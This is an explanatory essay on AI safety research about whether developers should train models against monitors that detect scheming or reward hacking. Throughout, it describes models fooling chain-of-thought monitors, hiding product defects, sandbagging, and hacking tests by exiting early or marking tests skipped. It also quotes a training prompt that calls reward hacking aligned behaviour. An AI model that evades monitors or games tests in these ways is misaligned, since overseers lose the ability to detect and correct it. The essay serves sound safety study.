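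OpenAI requires an automatic reviewer for all internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and has instructed the reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to require a safety case for every category of work, which is a reasoned argument that the work is adequately monitored. Any work that doesn't meet this requirement would be shut down automatically.

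## Whether to train on what a monitor finds

When a monitor finds misbehaviour, the developer can try to train it away, but this risks training the model to hide it. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* analyses this dilemma with a short calculation. The post is about scheming, in which a model pretends to share the developer's goals while pursuing others.

Suppose a training process produces an aligned model with probability a, a schemer that the monitor can catch with probability w, and a schemer that it can't catch with probability s. The three probabilities add up to 1. The post assumes that training against the monitor eliminates the detectable schemers, so only the other two outcomes remain. It also multiplies the ratio of a to s by some factor R. The new chance of an undetectable schemer is then

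s / (s + R × a)

If R is above 1, training favours aligned models, perhaps because the model learns a general lesson from the flagged examples. If R is below 1, training favours schemers that can hide.

Take a = 0.6, w = 0.3 and s = 0.1. With R at 1, the chance of an aligned model rises from 60% to 85.7%, but the chance of an undetectable schemer also rises, from 10% to 14.3%. To keep the second chance from rising, R has to be at least

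1 + w/a

which is 1.5 in this example. That is a strict condition. It is met only if the whole 30% goes to aligned models. If training made 29 of every 30 detectable schemers aligned and turned the last into an undetectable one, it would fail the test, because undetectable schemers would go from 10% to 11%. Yet the chance of getting any kind of schemer would have dropped from 40% to 11%.

Whether that trade is good depends on what the developer would otherwise do with a schemer they caught. If they would refuse to release it, training helps less. Without training, they would release nothing in 30% of cases, though 14.3% of the models they did release would be undetectable schemers. If they would release it anyway, even training with R at 1 is safer overall, provided a detectable schemer is more than about a seventh as dangerous as an undetectable one. The post makes a related exception for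 a developer who is about to hand everything over to AI, since even a detectable schemer could then be catastrophic.

### More flags, more caution

The more models the monitor catches, the larger R has to be. In this table, the chance of an undetectable schemer before training is always 10%.

| Detectable schemers | Aligned models | Undetectable schemers after training, R = 1 | R needed to break even |
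|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 11.1% | 1.13 |
| 30% | 60% | 14.3% | 1.5 |
| 60% | 30% | 25% | 3 |
| 80% | 10% | 50% | 9 |

This is counterintuitive, because more examples of bad behaviour should help training convey what the developer wants. According to the post, they do, but they also convey in more detail which failures the monitor can detect. The source of the examples matters too. A thousand flagged attempts from one model are a large training set but provide little evidence about w, because w is a share of models. If the flags come from many separately trained models, w is high, and some of those models would probably become undetectable schemers under pressure.

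The post suggests estimating w by taking several versions of a model with roughly the same training, such as rejected release candidates, and counting how many the monitor catches scheming. If it caught three out of ten, w would be about 0.3, but with so few models the true share could plausibly be from 7% to 65%. With s at 10%, the break-even R would then be between about 1.1 and 3.6.

R is much harder to estimate, because nobody can count undetectable schemers before or after training. The post suggests building several monitors whose errors seem unrelated, training against some of them and evaluating with the others. A commenter replied that there currently aren't enough such monitors. Wong and colleagues' results support the commenter, since training against one judge also made three judges from other developers much less accurate. R may vary even for a single method, since Zhou and Tao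 got mostly honest models with some random seeds and mostly cheating models with others.

People's guesses about R differ widely. MacDermott thinks almost any misaligned model is one small change away from passing a test, which gives an R of about 0.1 with his numbers. The post doesn't settle on a value, but it recommends against training in its main example, citing little evidence that the training would generalise well enough to break even. It notes that this replaces one rough judgement with another, about how well the training will generalise.

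### The case for never doing it

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned ones that are harder to detect. In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz turned this into a rule that developers should train on a model's final output and never on how the model arrived at it, or on what their tools reveal about that process.

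Mowshowitz's main evidence is OpenAI's 2025 experiment. Early in training, adding the monitor's verdicts to the reward made the model more capable without making it hack more. Only later did it learn to fool the monitor. He thinks this is because not hacking is easier to learn, but hacking unnoticed earns more reward, so the model learns to do that if training goes on long enough. A developer who relied on the monitor wouldn't notice the change. Companies are also tempted to ignore the rule, because the model looks better straight away and much of the long-term harm falls on other people.

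*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* relays Josh Levy's objection to how OpenAI set up the experiment. The monitor had access to the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could evade it just by keeping its intent out of the reasoning. If the monitor had had access to both, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than disguising both. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's model couldn't use longer reasoning to get past a code monitor and a reasoning monitor together, but Qwen3-4B, which wrote no reasoning, learned to get past judges that were shown everything it wrote.

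Neel Nanda raises a more basic objection in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. All training optimises an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, and he sees no principle that makes this acceptable for behaviour but not for a model's internals. So experiments have to settle the question. John Wentworth agrees that the two cases are alike but opposes both. He objects to training models on human approval of their outputs because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good. He would rather developers understood a model's internals well enough to write the right goals into them directly, which nobody can do yet.

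The rule doesn't guarantee candid reasoning either. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who warns that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could choose not to reveal its deception. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* also found that training on outputs alone can make the reasoning look safer than it is.

The rule is also hard to follow in practice. If users can see the reasoning, their ratings of the model will partly reflect it, and training on those ratings applies the pressure the company was trying to avoid. The company may also want to train the reasoning to be safe to show. Mowshowitz suggests having the model first decide, in a short hidden pass, whether its reasoning on a question will be fit to show, and hiding or summarising it if not.

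### Losing a measuring instrument

The commenter who doubted that R could be estimated takes a less absolute position: training against a monitor might work in theory, but developers should by default keep monitors as far from training as possible. The commenter argues this mainly because training ruins the monitor as a measuring instrument, and developers have no other instruments that are both trustworthy and independent of it. The commenter also worries that once the reasoning looks clean, a company will want to declare success, and it will be much harder for anyone to prove otherwise.

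OpenAI gives two reasons to expect a model's reasoning to stay informative if nobody trains on it. A model that is never penalised for its reasoning learns that it can reason freely, and training favours whatever reasoning helps it reach a high-scoring answer. The second reason applies only to misbehaviour that takes some thought, so it doesn't cover the fake cache.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, sees no strong principle that makes the chain of thought special. He thinks developers need at least one test that they never train on, and should avoid training on anything remotely similar. The chain of thought is his best candidate for that test. He would allow training a model to imitate good reasoning, or rewarding only results, but he wouldn't mix the two. Imitation is fairly safe but produces less capable models. Rewarding only results produces a lot of hacking, but the hacking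 remains visible in the reasoning. Mixing them can create conflicting rewards of the kind described earlier.

Keeping the monitor out of the reward may not be enough, though. Anwar and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Haskins, Chughtai and Engels (2026) in which GPT-OSS-120B learned concealment from documents. The first set taught the model to hide product defects when acting as a customer-support agent. The second described a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and said the model would face shutdown if the monitor found signs of concealment. Neither set contained examples of disguised reasoning, and nobody penalised the reasoning during training. Even so, the model kept denying defects while its reasoning revealed less about why. A company that publishes details of its monitors, or trains on text that discusses them, might therefore weaken them without using their verdicts.

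### Using some monitors and reserving others

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposes a compromise in which developers train on some signals and keep others for evaluation. Once a model has been trained against a monitor, a good score on that monitor is weak evidence that the model is aligned, because a misaligned model would probably score well too. A monitor kept out of training remains useful if it catches most of what the training monitor misses. If it finds a problem, the developer can try again.

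How well this works depends on how many kinds of cheat both monitors miss. Suppose each monitor misses 20 kinds out of 100, and training leaves only the 20 that the first one misses. If their errors are unrelated, the second monitor catches 16 of those 20. If both miss 15 of the same kinds, it catches only five.

Nanda's argument for using internals in training rests partly on how hard the monitor is to evade compared with doing the task honestly. Training tends to favour whichever way of doing well is easiest to learn. The monitor has to be extremely robust if the model can do well only by defeating it, but if there is also an honest way to do well, the monitor only needs to be harder to defeat than honesty is to learn. A coding task with solvable problems meets this second condition better than one where honest success is nearly impossible.

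Nanda also doubts that training on what a monitor finds would sacrifice much yet. He doesn't trust any existing lie detector, and thinks it is an open question whether tools for reading internals will ever be reliable enough to audit a model. This is an argument for researching the technique now rather than using it in the most capable models. Nanda isn't sure that using it in those models would do more good than harm. He doesn't expect companies to try it soon, because it would be awkward to build into their training software. Some commenters thought it would be easy, and one said it would take them a few days at most.

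Bronson Schoen argues for a held-out detector by considering what developers can still check after training on each signal. If they train on behaviour, they can still look for problems in the reasoning that produced it, and if they train on the reasoning, they can still look at the internals. But if they train on the internals and the bad behaviour disappears, they have no deeper signal left to check. Nanda replies that "internals" covers many different tools. If training defeats simple probes, more complex ones may still work, and a probe for a different concept may be unaffected.

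Nanda's reply has some experimental support. In the study that kept updating its probes, newly trained probes still detected dishonesty, although the model had no incentive to lie. Judges that read text have done worse. A different kind of evidence is therefore probably a safer reserved check than a second monitor of the same kind. In coding, that could mean hidden tests, but there is no equivalent for scheming.

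Schoen also expects companies to use any technique that helps with a product unless somebody has shown that it causes obfuscation. He thinks they should have to show that it doesn't. His example is deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of teaching a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Its first stage trains the model directly on examples of such reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* considers this probably fine, because the reasoning and the answer are supposed to follow the same rules. A commenter who had seen versions of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training said their reasoning lacked the strangest repetition in the final model. The commenter acknowledged that this doesn't show deliberative alignment was the cause, but a company could publish this sort of comparison before adopting a method.

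### Minor failures and signs of scheming

The decision can also depend on what the monitor has found. In the comments on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?*, a defender of the framework argues that it is reasonable to train against frequent failures that each do little harm, because developers learn little from seeing the same failure again and can use a model for safety research with more confidence once the failure has stopped. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* agrees about careless work and reward hacking but says that a company that catches a model scheming should probably just not deploy it.

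One objection is that a model trained to hide minor failures may become harder to monitor for serious ones. A commenter on that post fears this and says it is already happening as companies train on the chain of thought for ordinary product reasons. Nanda, who shares part of the concern, thinks that training a model to write tidier code is unlikely to harm audits, but that training against reward hacking might damage the ability to detect deception in general. The experiments in which models carried concealment over to new tasks give this concern some empirical support.

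It is also hard to tell which failures are minor. The defender's example of a frequent, low-harm failure is sandbagging. GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research might be a minor failure of this kind, or it might be a sign that the model doesn't want the research to succeed. Training the behaviour away would destroy evidence that could help to show which it is.

Developers can make good use of a few signs of scheming without penalising them. *Catching AIs red-handed*, an essay on what to do after catching a model trying to escape, suggests making many variations of the situation to see when the model tries again, and searching old logs with improved monitors for attempts that earlier monitors missed. It also suggests testing whether a newly trained model still cooperates with an escape attempt by the old one. Developers can also keep the evidence and use it, for example, to convince governments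 or their own management that the risk is real.

In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes an attempt with OpenAI to train scheming away using deliberative alignment. The attempt covered what he calls the easy case, in which nobody instructs the model to resist the training. In earlier work on "sleeper agents", researchers did give models such instructions. Even a good result in the easy case would be weak evidence that the training works on a model that already acts to preserve its goals.

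### Other ways to respond to a flag

Deleting the flagged attempts may also fail to keep misbehaviour out of a new model trained on the rest. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, MacDiarmid and colleagues filtered reward hacks out of one model's attempts and trained another model on what remained, but the new model still became misaligned and hacked rewards. This may have been subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from another model's text even though the text doesn't visibly express them. Several other responses don't use the monitor's verdicts as a reward, though only some have been tested.

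#### Repairing the task

If the model hacked because the task rewarded hacking, the most direct response is to fix the task. OpenAI did this by hand for two hacks. In one, the model ended the program before the tests could fail, and in the other, it marked the tests as skipped. Fixing the task removes the incentive to hack in every later attempt, including those the monitor would have missed.

Such repairs can still put models under the indirect pressure described in the first section. OpenAI has said it found no evidence of this effect, and nobody seems to have measured its size. There is better evidence that a task without loopholes is worth having. In Wang, Pham and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the model solved more problems genuinely after training without the leaked answers than after any of the filtering methods. But someone has to understand a loophole before closing it, and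 not every task has a test that can be made impossible to cheat.

#### Restarting from an earlier model

A developer can also go back to a version from before the misbehaviour appeared and train again. A commenter on *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* points out that if each run is independent, this matches the formula with R = 1. In the example at the start of this section, the developer would need about 1.4 runs on average to get a model that the monitor doesn't catch, and 14.3% of such models would be undetectable schemers.

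So restarting also raises the chance of an undetectable schemer above the original 10%. Its advantage over training against the monitor is that it doesn't push R below 1. But runs from the same starting point may not be independent. If the earlier version had an inclination to scheme that the monitor couldn't detect, every restart would inherit it. Restarting from an even earlier version helps, but takes more computing. There don't seem to be published measurements of how often restarting produces an honest model and how often one that hides better.

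#### Training only the correction

A proposal called "Add, don't replace" would train the model to correct its misbehaviour after being flagged, without training against the original misbehaviour. Suppose the monitor flags 5% of a model's actions. After each flag, the software prompts the model to try again without misbehaving, and training rewards the second action if it passes the monitor. Training doesn't update on the first action, so the model should continue to misbehave, and get caught, 5% of the time.

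The rate of flags on first actions should stay constant, so if it starts to fall, the training has probably spread to those actions. Developers could prevent this by confining the new training to a small set of add-on weights that the software switches on only for the second action.

The method's weak point is the correction, because the model has trained to get these second actions past the monitor. The monitor's approval of a correction therefore means less than its approval of a first action, and a developer would need a different check for corrections. The method also does not address first actions that the monitor misses, and no experiment has yet tested the method.

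#### Asking for the hack

Inoculation prompting, which Wichers et al. and Tan et al. introduced in 2025, takes almost the opposite approach. During training, developers ask the model for the bad behaviour or tell it that the behaviour is acceptable, and they remove the instruction afterwards. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as cutting the link between the flawed training reward and the model's behaviour in use. The model learns to hack when asked, so hacking doesn't have to become part of its normal behaviour.

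One prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) directly tells the model that the training run is meant to find weaknesses in its environments and that "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case." It also describes specific hacks, such as exiting the program before the tests run.

Khalifa and colleagues tried a milder version on Countdown-Code, the number puzzle with an editable test file. During training, they added a sentence telling the model that the test would pass perfectly if it did this without errors. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B hacked in nearly every attempt. When the researchers removed the sentence for the final test, both models almost stopped hacking.

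That is a striking result for such a simple change. The method also needs no monitor, so the model has nothing to evade. But the models still know how to hack, and a user's prompt that happens to resemble the training instruction could trigger it. A model that hacks in nearly every training attempt also gets little practice at solving the problem. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also warns that if the prompt asks for a hack and the model solves the problem honestly, rewarding the correct answer also rewards ignoring instructions.

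#### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues try to keep the monitor useful without showing its verdicts to the model. Their method, described earlier for a model that had learned to hide its hacks, rewards reasoning that helps predict the output. To focus training on the least informative attempts, it gives the same reward to every attempt in the most informative quarter of each group, so the model gains nothing by improving its best explanations further.

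They also applied it to the customer-support model that had learned concealment from documents. The table covers attempts in which the product had a defect:

| Model | Admitted the defect | Denied it | Denials the monitor caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the documents | 98.8% | 0.7% | 0% |
| After the documents | 17.3% | 55.6% | 39.5% |
| After the repair | 74.6% | 24.5% | 93.1% |

The model refused in the remaining cases. With the limit on changes to the output, denials that the monitor missed fell from about a third of these attempts to under 2%. The model stopped denying defects altogether when trained without the limit.

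The method also partly reversed the loss of monitorability caused by training for shorter reasoning. On science questions, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability score and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost score while keeping 73% of the reduction.

Models can also benefit from this training when nobody has damaged their reasoning first. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the researchers used two monitors and an activation probe to predict from part of a small DeepSeek model's reasoning whether its reply would be unsafe. Training the model improved their accuracy by 9 to 11 percentage points, with safe and unsafe replies weighted equally. On two similar benchmarks, the gain was 3 to 5 points. But more informative reasoning can be much longer. On science questions, GPT-OSS-120B's average reasoning length rose from 71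 sentences to 115 with a loose limit on changes to the output, and to 81 with a tighter one.

The training often changed what the model did as well as what it revealed. When the researchers combined reasoning and code from before and after the repair of the hacking model, the new reasoning accounted for most of the gain in correct solutions. The model had mainly switched to reasoning that led to honest code, rather than admitting its hacks. That is welcome, but it means the method can change the behaviour it is meant to reveal, and a developer who wants to study a schemer might lose the evidence.

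Of these alternatives, inoculation prompting and training for informative reasoning have the most direct experimental support, but the experiments used small or artificially corrupted models. Anwar and colleagues have not yet tested whether their gains survive further training or pressure to evade a monitor after the repair. If the gains don't survive, a company would have to repeat the repair after every later stage of training and check each time that the reasoning still showed what the model was doing.
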